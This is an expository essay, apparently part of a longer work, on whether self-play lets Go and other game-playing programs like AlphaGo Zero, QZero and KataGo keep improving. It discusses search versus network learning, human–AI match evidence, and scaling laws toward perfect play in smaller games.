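Search can reveal the mistake if it looks far enough ahead to reach the point where the rules remove the group from the board. To get there, it must explore a line of play that the network rates poorly, perhaps for dozens of moves. Game results may also correct the error, but only if one of the players evaluates the group as possibly unsafe and attacks it.

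AlphaGo Zero had roughly this sort of trouble with ladders. In a ladder, one player chases a group diagonally across the board, leaving it a single liberty after each move, until the group runs into the edge or a friendly stone in its path rescues it. Human beginners learn about ladders in their first lessons, but Silver and colleagues were surprised to find that AlphaGo Zero understood them only much later in training, after it had learned far subtler ideas. They do not explain the delay. A likely reason is that a ladder can run across the whole board before the outcome is settled, so a search that stops halfway has to rely on the network's estimate of who is winning. The program eventually learned ladders, which shows that the loop can correct this kind of error, though slowly.

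After 29 million games, at the end of AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run, search was clearly still finding much better moves than the network alone. The best evidence is a tournament in which Silver and colleagues entered the final network twice, once with search and once playing the move it gave the highest probability. It rated 5,185 with five seconds of search per move and 3,055 without search. Ratings that far apart are not precise, but taken literally, the gap of 2,130 Elo points means that the network without search would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search.

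The same gap is a less encouraging sign of how well the network can learn. The network had trained on the search's better moves for 40 days and still could not find most of them by itself. Some of the gap comes from the longer thinking time in the tournament, about twelve times what the program had in training. Some may be permanent, because a network of fixed size does a fixed amount of calculation per position, and some positions need more. A larger network could learn more. The second premise requires the search to keep finding better moves and the network to keep learning from them. AlphaGo Zero's results are stronger evidence for the search than for the network.

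### A target for every move

Jang learned from a bug how useful it is to train a network on moves found by search. When he rebuilt AlphaGo, he had his program play against KataGo and trained the network to copy the winner's moves. The program's win rate rose to about 50% and stayed there for weeks.

Jang explained the problem on the Dwarkesh Podcast with an imaginary match. Two equal players play 100 games of 300 moves each, and one of them wins 51. Nothing unusual happens in 99 of the games, and a single brilliant move decides the other. Copying the winners gives the network 15,000 moves to learn from, 150 per game. Only one is worth learning, and the results don't show which. The other 14,999, which the players would have made anyway, are noise that obscures it. According to Jang, the noise also grows with the square of the game's length, which makes Go particularly unsuitable for this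 approach. He added that it can still work with millions of games and a good way to discount moves that were merely average.

With search, the same 100 games provide 30,000 positions, each with a suggested move, regardless of who won. Search may find 150 useful corrections even for a player who was losing throughout a game. Jang compares this to teaching a self-driving car to steer back after it has drifted off the road, however it got there.

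Anthony and colleagues had tested this difference in Hex. They trained some networks by expert iteration and others by REINFORCE, a standard method that strengthens the moves from won games and weakens those from lost ones. Expert iteration produced the better player.

The value network behind these targets still has to learn which positions are good from one result per game. This is easier than learning which moves were responsible for the result, because thousands of games pass through similar positions and the network can average their results. The search can then compare moves by the positions they lead to.

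### Learning Go without search

*Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* describes QZero, a program from the Chinese company NetEase that learned Go without any look-ahead during training. Its single network gives every legal move a value, called a Q-value, and the program turns these values into probabilities that favour the higher-valued moves. In self-play, it chooses each move at random according to these probabilities.

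The training target for a move comes from the position it led to. Leaving out a term that encourages varied play, the target is

r − Σ π(a′) Q(a′)

where r is the reward, which is zero until the game ends. The sum runs over the opponent's possible replies a′ and multiplies the probability π of each reply by its Q-value. It gives the average value of the position for the opponent, and the minus sign turns this into a value for the player who moved. The last move of a game gets the real result as its target. The move before it then learns from the corrected value of the last one, and so on backwards, much as in the imaginary table. So QZero also has a target for every move, but it looks only one move beyond the one it is judging, and only along games it has already played.

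Training a network on its own estimates is a problem when those estimates are random. The first three training attempts failed. Each time, the network ended up giving every move the same value and never recovered. Equal values produce almost no error under this formula except on the last move of a game, because the targets for earlier moves come from the network's own estimates. NetEase's researchers then added what they call an ignition stage, in which the network first learns the value of every move directly from the final result of the game. All three attempts with ignition succeeded.

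The QZero project ran for five months on seven consumer graphics cards, with frequent changes to the training settings in the first two months. One card played the games and six trained the network. AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to play games and 64 to train. QZero could learn from so few new games partly because it stored up to 150 million recent positions and trained on them repeatedly.

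QZero settled at 5D, a strong amateur rank, on an online platform where ranks run from 18K at the bottom to 9D at the top. The researchers estimate its Elo rating at 2,000 to 2,100. When they call this comparable to AlphaGo, they mean AlphaGo's network without search, which they put at about 2,200. AlphaGo Zero's network without search is rated roughly 1,000 points above QZero. QZero also did not learn only from wins and losses, because its reward included a bonus for the margin. A win by half a point earned about 5.4 and a win by fifty points about 8.4.

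QZero shows that a network learning from its own games can improve on its own play without search. It went from random moves to 5D using only the rules and the results of its games. Whether it could surpass the best humans this way is unknown. It was still improving steadily against its earlier versions when the researchers tested it, so it may have been far from its limit, and it had used a tiny fraction of AlphaZero's hardware. QZero uses for training the computation that AlphaGo used for search, but the results don't show which approach gets further with the same amount. The researchers leave that comparison to readers with larger resources.

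## Whether self-play has passed human knowledge of Go

Self-taught programs that use search now beat the best human players by a wide margin, but it is harder to tell whether they have gone beyond human knowledge. A program could win by making fewer mistakes, without finding anything new. It could also find new things and still lack some knowledge that any club player has. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) draws human and machine knowledge as two overlapping circles. There is good evidence that self-play programs know some things people don't, but much less evidence that they know everything people do.

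### Beating the strongest players

Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero twice, each time from random moves. The first run took three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours the program had overtaken the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, which had taken several months to train. After 72 hours the two programs played 100 games under the time limits of Lee's match, which gave each player two hours and then three one-minute overtime periods. AlphaGo Zero won all 100. It ran on four of Google's specialised chips and its opponent on 48.

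The second run used a larger network and took 40 days and 29 million games. This time the opponent was AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against the strongest professionals in January 2017. Master used the same learning method, but it started from human games and its designers had added Go knowledge by hand. AlphaGo Zero won 89 games to 11. In a tournament with faster games, it earned a rating of 5,185, compared with 4,858 for Master and 3,739 for the version that beat Lee. Its 327-point lead over Master corresponds to an expected win rate of 87%, close to the 89% it achieved in the match.

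AlphaGo Zero did not play a human in any of these tests. The inference that it would beat one rests on its wins against Master, which beats professionals. The margins are large enough to make this hard to doubt, but the size of the gap is less certain. Silver and colleagues included two matches against humans in their ratings because AlphaGo's ratings were unrealistically high without them. Beheim (2025) notes in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* that no human player has reached a rating above 3,900. AlphaGo Zero's rating is 1,285 points higher than that, which would imply that a player rated 3,900 wins about one game in 1,600 against it, but nobody has played enough games to check.

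Without search, AlphaGo Zero was rated 3,055, below the usual range for top professionals and below the 2015 AlphaGo's 3,144. So on this scale, the network alone was weaker than top professionals who had time to think ahead, and it surpassed the best humans only when combined with search.

### The same network trained on human games

To find out how much self-play contributed, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict the human player's next move in amateur games from KGS, an online Go server. When they tested it on professional games, its first choice matched the move played 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero's network after the three-day run and 51.3% after the 40-day run. The human-trained player was also stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours and ended up much better.

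AlphaGo Zero was therefore better at Go despite being worse at predicting professionals' moves. It also seems to have been better at judging who was winning their games, although it had not trained on any human games. Silver and colleagues measured how far each network's estimates were from the actual results, on a scale where always answering "50%" gives an error of 0.25. The human-trained network had an error of 0.207 and the three-day AlphaGo Zero 0.177. (They write the opposite in one sentence, but it doesn't fit their own table.)

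The human-trained network learned from amateur games, so the comparison does not show that human knowledge holds a program back. A network trained on professional games might have done better. Starting from human games also does not prevent superhuman play, since Master started that way and then won 60 games in a row against professionals. The human start may explain why Master lost to AlphaGo Zero, but Master also used hand-made features that AlphaGo Zero lacked, and the match cannot separate the two explanations.

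The method also worked in other games. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained AlphaZero separately on chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. It overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the champion shogi program Elmo in less than two. In 100-game matches, it beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. In Go, it beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40. During its chess training, AlphaZero found and frequently played each of the twelve most popular human openings without learning from people, so human and machine knowledge of chess evidently have a lot in common.

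### Two handicap stones in Seoul

The best recent measure of the gap between people and programs is a July 2026 match in Seoul, where Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1. He received a two-stone handicap in every game, equivalent to a lead of 18.5 points according to The Korea Times. Some headlines left out the handicap, including IBTimes Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

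| Date | Winner | Margin | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | KataGo | Shin resigned | 245 |
| 19 July | Shin | 4.5 points | 290 |
| 21 July | Shin | 11.5 points | 221 |

Shin had five hours per game, then one 30-second overtime period. KataGo had no overall limit but had to play each move within 20 seconds. It ran on four consumer graphics cards, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *2분25초나 걸린 ‘신’의 첫수, 최강 카타고 허를 찔렀다*. More hardware or more time per move would probably have made it stronger, so the result applies to this particular set-up.

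Before the match, Shin called it "currently impossible" to beat AI in an even game. Even with the two stones, he put his chance of beating KataGo at about 10%, Chosun Ilbo reported. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘바둑’ 신진서, 현존 최강 ‘카타고’에 첫 공식 승리···이세돌 10년 만에 AI 넘었다* reports that KataGo had won a fair number of games against opponents who took three or even four stones. The Korea Times mentions analysts who thought six stones might be necessary.

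If Shin's chance in each game had been 10%, he would have won at least two of the three games only about 3% of the time, so he had probably underestimated himself. But with a 30% chance per game, he would still have won the series about one time in five. Three games are too few to show that two stones make the contest even. Shin said afterwards of that handicap, "I still can't say with confidence that I can consistently beat KataGo."

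KataGo made up about 14 of the 18.5 points in the second game and 7 in the third. These figures are a poor measure of how many points stronger it is, because a player who is ahead can give up points for safety. Shin had planned to avoid fighting and protect his lead. He told reporters that this would hardly work in an even game, where he would have to return to his usual aggressive style and create complications. The match therefore tested how well the best human can hold a lead against KataGo, but not whether he could gain one from an even start, which he doesn't expect to do.

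Human players may also have become stronger. Park Jung-sang, a professional who commented on the match, said that even three stones would have been difficult if people had not spent ten years learning from AI. Chosun Ilbo reports an estimate that the 2016 AlphaGo would need three stones against today's KataGo. If Shin needs only two, he would be stronger than the program that beat Lee Sedol. Both numbers are too rough to establish that, but the idea is no longer absurd.

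### Corner sequences and move 37

Professionals study joseki, standard sequences of moves in a corner that usually give both sides a fair result. AlphaGo Zero discovered several common joseki by itself. After ten hours of training, its most frequent corner sequence contained a weak move. At 47 hours, it most often played an invasion of the corner that is also common among professionals, and it later switched to a new variation of that invasion. Silver and colleagues report that the joseki it finally preferred were previously unknown.

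AlphaGo Zero had played the human sequence many times before switching to the new one, so it had not simply failed to find the old one. By the end of the run it was also far stronger than the program that had beaten Lee Sedol. Both facts suggest the new variation is at least as good as the old one, though nobody can prove it without knowing perfect play.

The most famous new move came earlier, in 2016, when AlphaGo played it against Lee Sedol as the 37th move of their second game, counting both players' moves. AlphaGo put the chance that a human would choose it at 1 in 10,000, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann and colleagues, 2022). That number measures only how unusual the move was, but Schut and colleagues also call the move exceptionally strong and treat it as the prime example of knowledge that only a machine had.

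AlphaGo Zero's new joseki are better evidence than AlphaGo's famous Move 37 of what a program can find without learning from human games. The version of AlphaGo that played Move 37 had learned from human games before it trained by self-play, so the move shows that a program can go beyond the human play it learned from.

Some of the difference between human and machine play may also come from human fashion. Beheim describes an opening move that became popular in the late 1980s and had a respectable win rate. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the greatest players of the century, called it poor, and professionals soon stopped playing it. If experts drop moves because a famous player dislikes them, a program that learns from scratch will sometimes surprise them without understanding the game any better than they do.

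### Whether people could learn from the programs

If programs have found better ways to play, people who study them should improve. Minkyu Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, tested this on 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each of the first 60 moves of a game, they used KataGo to estimate the player's chance of winning after the human's move and after KataGo's choice. The human's move scored 100 minus the difference in percentage points, so a move that gave a 47% chance where KataGo's choice gave 50% scored 97.

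Human scores changed little from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply. The researchers also found the point in each game where the sequence of moves first differed from every earlier game in their collection. After AlphaGo, professionals left the known paths sooner. The moves with which they left them had also become better:

| Type of move | Gain in quality after AlphaGo | Quality compared with familiar moves |
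|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.60 points | – |
| New | 1.11 points | 0.61 points worse before, 0.09 worse after |

Before AlphaGo, a professional's new move was usually slightly worse than a familiar one. Afterwards the difference almost disappeared, although new moves were still not better on average.

The professionals seem to have learned something more general than a memorised list of KataGo's moves. About 40% of all human moves matched KataGo's choice, but when Shin and colleagues removed these, the rest still showed a similar improvement. Moves 21 to 50 did too, and players can't rely on memory alone for these because 99% of games no longer follow any known sequence by move 21. Replies also improved when the opponent had just departed from KataGo's choice.

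A more serious problem is that the moves were scored using KataGo's estimates. KataGo is so much stronger than any professional that the moves it rates higher are probably better on average. But professionals who learn to play like KataGo will score higher even where it is systematically wrong, so copying its errors would count as human progress. None of the tests for memorisation can detect this, because they all use the same estimates.

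The timing alone also doesn't prove that the programs caused the change. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that provides better evidence. Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while comparable players with access did.

The programs changed the beginning of the game much less. Beheim studied 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024 and classified them by their first two moves. The mix of openings shifted abruptly in 2018, but the rate of change soon fell back to what it had been before AlphaGo. No new families of openings appeared, whereas players in the 1930s had explored entirely new kinds of opening play. These findings are compatible with those of Shin and colleagues, who looked at where a game leaves known sequences, because games that begin with the same two moves can still continue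 very differently. The likely explanation is that human players had already found good first moves, and self-play gave them better ways to continue.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tried to extract knowledge that only the machine had from AlphaZero, in chess rather than Go. They looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that were stronger along the line of play its search selected than along lines it rejected. Each pattern was a candidate for a concept, which they define as a unit of knowledge that one player can teach another.

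To check whether a candidate concept was teachable, the researchers trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions where the concept applied, then measured how often it chose the finished program's moves in new positions of the same kind. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. To check whether the remaining concepts were new, the researchers compared how well they could reconstruct each one from AlphaZero's games and from human grandmasters' games. They dropped concepts that did not fit AlphaZero's games consistently better, which removed 27.1% of those remaining.

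Four grandmasters who held or had held world championship titles then tried to learn the surviving concepts. They first attempted a set of puzzles, next studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. In total, they solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 (47%) afterwards. All four improved, though by very different amounts. One went from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12 and another from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15.

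In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, where Black could chase it away by advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens the black king, so the extra bishop move isn't wasted. A few moves later, AlphaZero can give up its queen, the most valuable piece, for two lesser ones and still have the better position. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose. The plan combined elements familiar to chess players in a new way.

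The experiment was small, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may simply have encouraged the grandmasters to look for stranger moves. The study also counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's, so it has the same weakness as scoring Go professionals with KataGo. Still, if the programs' advantage came only from calculating faster, a few dozen examples should not have helped world-class players find AlphaZero's moves in positions they had never seen. The results suggest that AlphaZero's play relies at least partly on ideas that people had missed but can learn.

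### What people know and programs may not

Silver and colleagues list a great deal of human Go knowledge that AlphaGo Zero rediscovered, including openings, tactics, the life and death of groups, endgame play, and the balance of influence and territory. It learned ladders late, when its understanding of the game was already sophisticated, although humans usually learn them as beginners.

The ladders show that a program need not acquire human knowledge in the order people do. Someone who sees it handle a difficult concept well cannot assume that it has mastered the easier ones. AlphaGo Zero did eventually learn ladders, so the finished program didn't lack this knowledge. Silver and colleagues don't report how strong it was before it learned them.

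Match results are a poor way to find the remaining gaps. Suppose a program misjudges a kind of position that comes up naturally in one game out of a thousand. A 100-game match has about a 90% chance of never including one. Even if the program loses every game where such a position comes up, correcting the mistake would hardly change its rating. But an opponent who knows how to create the position could do so in every game.

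Methods that look inside the network have a different limitation, because they can miss human knowledge that the network cannot represent. Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network and counted the independent patterns of activity each set produced, as evidence that AlphaZero knows things people do not. In the last of the network's main layers, AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 patterns and the human games 7,857. This suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something extra, but it doesn't rule out that human games do too, since knowledge the network cannot represent need not add any patterns to the count.

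A more direct test is to look for positions that people play correctly and a superhuman program misplays. Researchers have found some in Go, including shapes that ordinary amateurs understand (see *How weak players beat superhuman Go programs*). KataGo can therefore give the world's best player a two-stone handicap and still be hard to beat, yet misplay positions that much weaker players understand.

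## How much room for improvement is left

The best human player needs about two handicap stones against KataGo, so there is room to improve on human play. It is much harder to tell how much better than KataGo a program could be.

### Why improvement has to end

Each of the 361 points on a Go board is empty, black or white, so the board has at most 3^361 arrangements, or about 10^172. If the rules strictly ban repeated arrangements, the number of possible games is also finite. Ernst Zermelo studied chess along these lines in 1913. Under the theorem named after him, in a finite game where two players take turns, see everything and use no dice, either one player can force a win or both can force at least a draw. A komi that includes a half point rules out draws in Go, so one colour has a forced win from the empty board.

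If both sides play Go perfectly for the score, Black finishes ahead by a fixed number of points before komi. White wins if komi is larger than that number, and Black wins if it is smaller. Nobody knows the number for the full board.

A perfect player wins every game with the favoured colour, so if the players take Black and White equally often, no opponent can win more than half the games against it. A program that reaches perfect play cannot improve further, so self-play in Go cannot be open-ended in Schaul's sense of improving without limit. The optimistic answer is the weaker claim that self-play will not plateau before perfect play. That is still a strong claim, because perfect play could be so far off that no program ever gets near it.

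### Elo, points and stones

Elo ratings do not show how close a program is to perfect play. The zero of the scale is arbitrary, and KataGo's public rating graph sets it at random play, according to KataGo's designer, David Wu, who posts as lightvector in the forum thread *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks*. One network discussed there had a rating of about 13,227, which is the sum of many small steps up from random play.

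The same average lead in points also produces a larger Elo gap as players become more accurate. Suppose one player finishes two points ahead on average, and the margins follow a bell curve around that average. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the better player wins 54% of games, a gap of 28 Elo. If both players are so accurate that the standard deviation is 2 points, the better player wins 84%, a gap of 290 Elo, which is about ten times as large.

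Very close to perfect play, the measured gap in strength between players can shrink again. Two nearly flawless players would each win with the favoured colour and split the match, even if one made more small errors.

Points are a better measure because they have a fixed zero, which is perfect play. A move's loss is the number of points it gives up compared with the best move, assuming perfect play afterwards. A player's total loss over a game is the number of points they would give up to a perfect opponent. A program that lost a tenth of a point per move would lose 12 points over 120 moves. Shin's two-stone handicap was worth 18.5 points, so with the same handicap the program would beat a perfect player.

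Nobody can measure these losses on the full board, so any figure for the handicap that a perfect player could give KataGo is a guess. Chosun Ilbo estimated that the 2016 AlphaGo would need about three stones against today's KataGo. AlphaGo Zero was rated 1,446 Elo points above that version, which beat Lee Sedol. If KataGo is at least as strong as AlphaGo Zero, those three stones correspond to a gap of at least 1,446 points, and another thousand points might be worth two stones or fewer.

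The answer also depends on how the perfect player chooses its moves when it is losing. At the start of a handicap game, every move by White loses against perfect play. White would not know from a list of perfect moves which positions KataGo is most likely to misplay, so it would also need some skill at setting traps.

### Open-endedness as novelty

A different definition of open-endedness comes from Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. It concerns a system that produces a series of things, which they call artifacts, and an observer who tries to predict them. The system is open-ended for that observer if the artifacts are both novel and learnable. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact number T after seeing the first t. The two conditions are:

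- Novelty: for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ for which the expected ℓ(t, T′) is greater than the expected ℓ(t, T).
- Learnability: for any t < t′ < T, the expected ℓ(t′, T) is less than the expected ℓ(t, T).

Future artifacts eventually become harder to predict for an observer who stops learning, but seeing more of the series always makes them easier to predict. A television showing random noise fails this test because it shows nothing new once the viewer has learned what noise looks like. A television that keeps changing to unrelated channels also fails, because past channels don't help the viewer predict the next one.

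Hughes and colleagues give AlphaGo as their first example of an open-ended system, treating the successive versions of its policy as the artifacts it produces. Its moves surprised professionals, people could learn from them, and later versions could still beat a human who had learned from earlier ones. Hughes and colleagues also claim that people who study AlphaGo win more often against it, but they cite Shin and colleagues, who studied games between professionals, not games against AlphaGo.

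This definition does not require a program to get stronger. A series of equally strong programs with increasingly strange styles could meet it, as long as an observer could learn from each one. A program that kept getting stronger through ideas too subtle for people to learn would not. Hughes and colleagues also allow a system to be open-ended for a limited time. Their example is AdA, an agent trained on a huge range of tasks in a simulated 3D world, whose novelty began to level off after about a month. AlphaGo could therefore be open-ended for human observers throughout its training and still remain several stones weaker than perfect play.

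### How strength grows with computation

The optimistic answer is easier to test in games where perfect play is known. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The boards ranged from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. The program MoHex can play perfectly at these sizes, so Jones could set perfect play to zero Elo and measure how far below it each network was.

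For each amount of training computation, Jones took the best player and fitted a formula to the results. Leaving out the flat stretch at the start, where players are still close to random, it is

Elo = 510 × log₁₀(C) − 430 × n − 4,400, with a maximum of 0

where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training and n is the number of points along one side of the board. On a 9-by-9 board, the formula reaches zero when C is about 1.6 × 10^16. With a tenth of that computation, the rating is −510, and the player would win about 5% of its games against a perfect one. Doubling the computation adds about 154 Elo, enough to win roughly 70% of games against the earlier player.

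Jones points out that this is close to what happens in a simple guessing game where each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins two thirds of the time. Perhaps each Hex player in effect has a pool of strategies proportional to its computation, and the player with the better strategy wins, but Jones says the resemblance may be a coincidence.

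In Hex, the computation needed for perfect play rises about sevenfold each time the board grows by one row and one column. If this continued up to a 19-by-19 board, far beyond the sizes Jones tested, perfect play would take nearly 300 million times as much computation as on a 9-by-9 board. Go may not follow the same rule, but the example illustrates how a game can have a definite limit to improvement that takes more computation to reach than anyone can supply.

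Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found similar patterns in Connect Four and Pentago. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a vertical board and try to get four in a row. In Pentago they need five in a row, and each turn ends with rotating a quarter of the board. The expected score of player i against player j follows the formula

E = 1 / (1 + (X_j / X_i)^α)

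where X is either the training computation or the number of adjustable weights in the network. For computation, α is 0.55 in both games. A player with ten times the computation of its opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 0.1^0.55), or 78%. This corresponds to 400 × 0.55 = 220 Elo. For network size, α is 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago, provided that training lasts long enough.

| Game | Tenfold increase in | Elo gain | Expected score against the smaller player |
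|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | Training computation | about 500 | 95% |
| Connect Four | Training computation | 220 | 78% |
| Pentago | Training computation | 220 | 78% |
| Connect Four | Network size | 352 | 88% |
| Pentago | Network size | 348 | 88% |

In all three games, each tenfold increase in computation added about the same number of Elo points until the players came close to perfect play. This is good evidence for the optimistic answer, at least in games this small. But it also means that equal gains in Elo require ever larger additions of computation. lightvector says this logarithmic relationship holds across many games as a general first approximation, and recommends comparing Elo with the logarithm of the amount of training data rather than the amount itself.

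The Elo curves of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero both ended in long stretches with little improvement. Neumann and Gros suggest that the networks were too small for the computation used to train them. If the relationship they found between computation and the best network size in Connect Four and Pentago also held for Go, the best network for AlphaGo Zero's computation could have been up to a hundred times larger. This is only a possibility, because the two small games differ from Go in many ways and Neumann and Gros used a simpler kind of network. But a flat curve may reflect the limits of a particular network, and there may still be plenty of room for stronger play.

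### When larger networks play worse

More computation does not always help. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained AlphaZero players for checkers and for Oware, a board game in which players capture seeds. Strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. The Oware players had not reached perfect play, because others trained with different settings achieved higher ratings.

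The larger Oware networks became better at evaluating positions near the end of the game and worse at evaluating the opening. The largest network's errors on opening positions shrank early in training but later grew again, while its evaluations of late positions kept improving. The loss mattered more than the gain because search can solve most late positions even without a good network, while play in the opening depends on the network's evaluations.

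Neumann and Gros trace the problem to how games of checkers and Oware end. In both, players remove pieces until the board is nearly empty, so many different games end in the same few positions. These positions appear very often in the training data, and their results are fixed. The value of an opening position changes whenever the players improve, so the network has to keep relearning it. Neumann and Gros propose that a large network stays accurate on the fixed late positions but loses accuracy on the opening. This explanation is incomplete, because removing the late turns from training does not solve the problem.

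Go should be less vulnerable to this, because games usually end with many stones on the board and two games rarely end in the same position. Neumann and Gros did not train Go programs to test this idea, but KataGo's records support it. On day 117 of KataGo's 2020 training run, its network with 40 blocks (groups of layers) was rated 158 points above its 20-block network when both used the same number of visits.

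### KataGo's training history

Better methods can make up for less computation. DeepMind's main Go run for AlphaZero used about 41 TPU-years, equivalent to running one of Google's specialised chips for 41 years. KataGo's 2019 run used about 1.4 GPU-years on graphics cards. The two kinds of chip are not directly comparable. However, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* compares KataGo with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, which used about 74 GPU-years on the same model of card. KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo with about one fiftieth of the computation. KataGo's 2020 run was more efficient still, and overtook the 19-day run of 2019 within 12 to 14 days.

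KataGo's published history of the 2020 run gives ratings for selected networks, all at 1,200 visits per move. These ratings use a different zero point from those in the public rating graph.

| Day of training | Elo | Network |
|---|---|---|
| 15.5 | 959 | 20 blocks |
| 38.5 | 1,293 | 20 blocks |
| 78 | 1,554 | 40 blocks |
| 117 | 1,687 | 40 blocks |
| 145.5 | 1,690 | 40 blocks |
| 150 | 1,788 | 40 blocks, smaller learning steps |
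| 157 | 1,919 | 40 blocks, smaller steps again |

The program gained about 14.5 Elo points a day between days 15.5 and 38.5, but only 3.4 a day between days 78 and 117. The gains per doubling of training time were much steadier, at about 250 and 230 points. The project had also added graphics cards and larger networks, so these figures do not isolate the effect of training time. Still, the slowdown looks roughly like logarithmic growth and does not by itself suggest that a limit was near.

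The 40-block network then gained almost nothing between days 117 and 145.5, which could have been mistaken for the limit of self-play. KataGo's developers then lowered the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the network. Smaller steps can settle on details that larger ones overshoot. The rating rose by 229 points in less than two weeks, so the final network should win about 79% of its games against the network from day 145.5. The developers had also been experimenting with outside data since day 117, but they attribute the large gains to the lower learning rate.

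The public run, which uses volunteers' computers, continued from the best network of the 2020 run. By spring 2024, KataGo's website listed 59.7 million training games and 732 networks. Volunteers had contributed about 132,000 games in the previous week. At that pace, doubling the number of games would take almost nine years. If a doubling raised the rating by 230 to 250 Elo points, as in the 2020 run, new games alone would add fewer than 30 points a year. The rating curve would look almost flat even if the program were still far from perfect play.

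Larger networks are another way to improve. In May 2024 the KataGo project added one that takes longer to evaluate each position. Based on users' tests, KataGo's developers expected such networks to be stronger than the previous series even with the same total thinking time. The public training run was still going in 2026. Its progress per game has probably slowed, as logarithmic growth would predict, but a slowdown would not show whether it is approaching perfect play. A gain against an older network shows that the older one was imperfect, but not how much the new one can still improve.

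According to KataGo's website, even the measured gains may be mildly inflated, because the networks only play other KataGo networks. Suppose one version misjudges a kind of corner fight, and its successor learns to exploit the mistake. The successor will win many of their games and gain rating points, but the improvement may not help at all against an outside opponent that never made that mistake.

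Large rating gaps are especially uncertain because they add up many small ones. lightvector explains that a gap of 1,150 points means something like six steps, with the stronger player at each step winning three games for every loss. It does not mean that the top player has been observed beating the bottom one 750 times for every loss. KataGo's 2020 ratings used a varied selection of older networks to reduce the risk of rock-paper-scissors cycles (see *When beating the previous version is not improvement*). Even so, its developers say they would not be surprised if a network rated 400 points higher won slightly fewer than ten games for every loss.

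Neumann and Gros recalculated their Connect Four ratings using only games between the self-play players and versions of a perfect solver weakened to different degrees. Strength grew with network size at almost the same rate as before, so in this game the steady gains were not just a product of similar players competing with one another. Nobody can run the same test in full-board Go, because it has no perfect solver.

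### Games where the answer is known

In Connect Four, the largest self-play networks came within 10 Elo points of a perfect solver. A player 10 points behind has an expected score of 48.6%. In Pentago, Neumann and Gros built a nearly perfect opponent by giving their best player ten times as much search and a 4-terabyte database that guaranteed perfect play for the first 17 moves. The largest networks came close to its level.

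Jones's best Hex players won about half their games against MoHex in 128-game tests on every board size. Training a nearly perfect player for the 9-by-9 board took a little under three hours on a single graphics card. Self-play can therefore reach a level where even a perfect opponent has little or no advantage.

Networks that do well in these matches can still misjudge positions. Neumann and Gros compared the value estimates of Connect Four networks with the solver's answers and found larger errors in positions that came up less often in the networks' games. Most of these positions were easier for a conventional solver, because they came later in the game and left fewer continuations to check. Larger networks were more accurate overall but showed the same pattern.

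Small-board Go is the closest test for full-board Go. In May 2020, KataGo topped the 9-by-9 ladder of CGOS, a server where Go programs play each other. It played more than 100 games against other top programs, including many trained specially for that board. Against the strongest few, it won close to half its games, drew nearly all the rest and lost one. The many draws might mean that these programs were close to perfect play, or that they shared the same mistakes.

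In 2023 the KataGo project spent several months training a network only on 9-by-9 games that began from many different positions. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, these included large sets of positions that the main networks had seriously misjudged. KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* describes this network as much stronger on that board than the networks from the main run. The main networks had been trained mostly for general use, so the gain shows that they had room to improve at 9-by-9 Go, but it doesn't show how much further the specialised network could improve.

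The project used this network to build opening books, huge collections of analysed 9-by-9 positions. If the analysis were still far from perfect, expanding a book should overturn many of its main conclusions. The *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) increased the data by about 70%. Most openings that the older book had judged as draws remained draws, and the developer knew of no major opening that the new analysis had refuted. Deeper in the book, though, some evaluations flipped from winning to losing. The main lines may well be correct, but the update doesn't prove it, because the same program produced both sets of evaluations.

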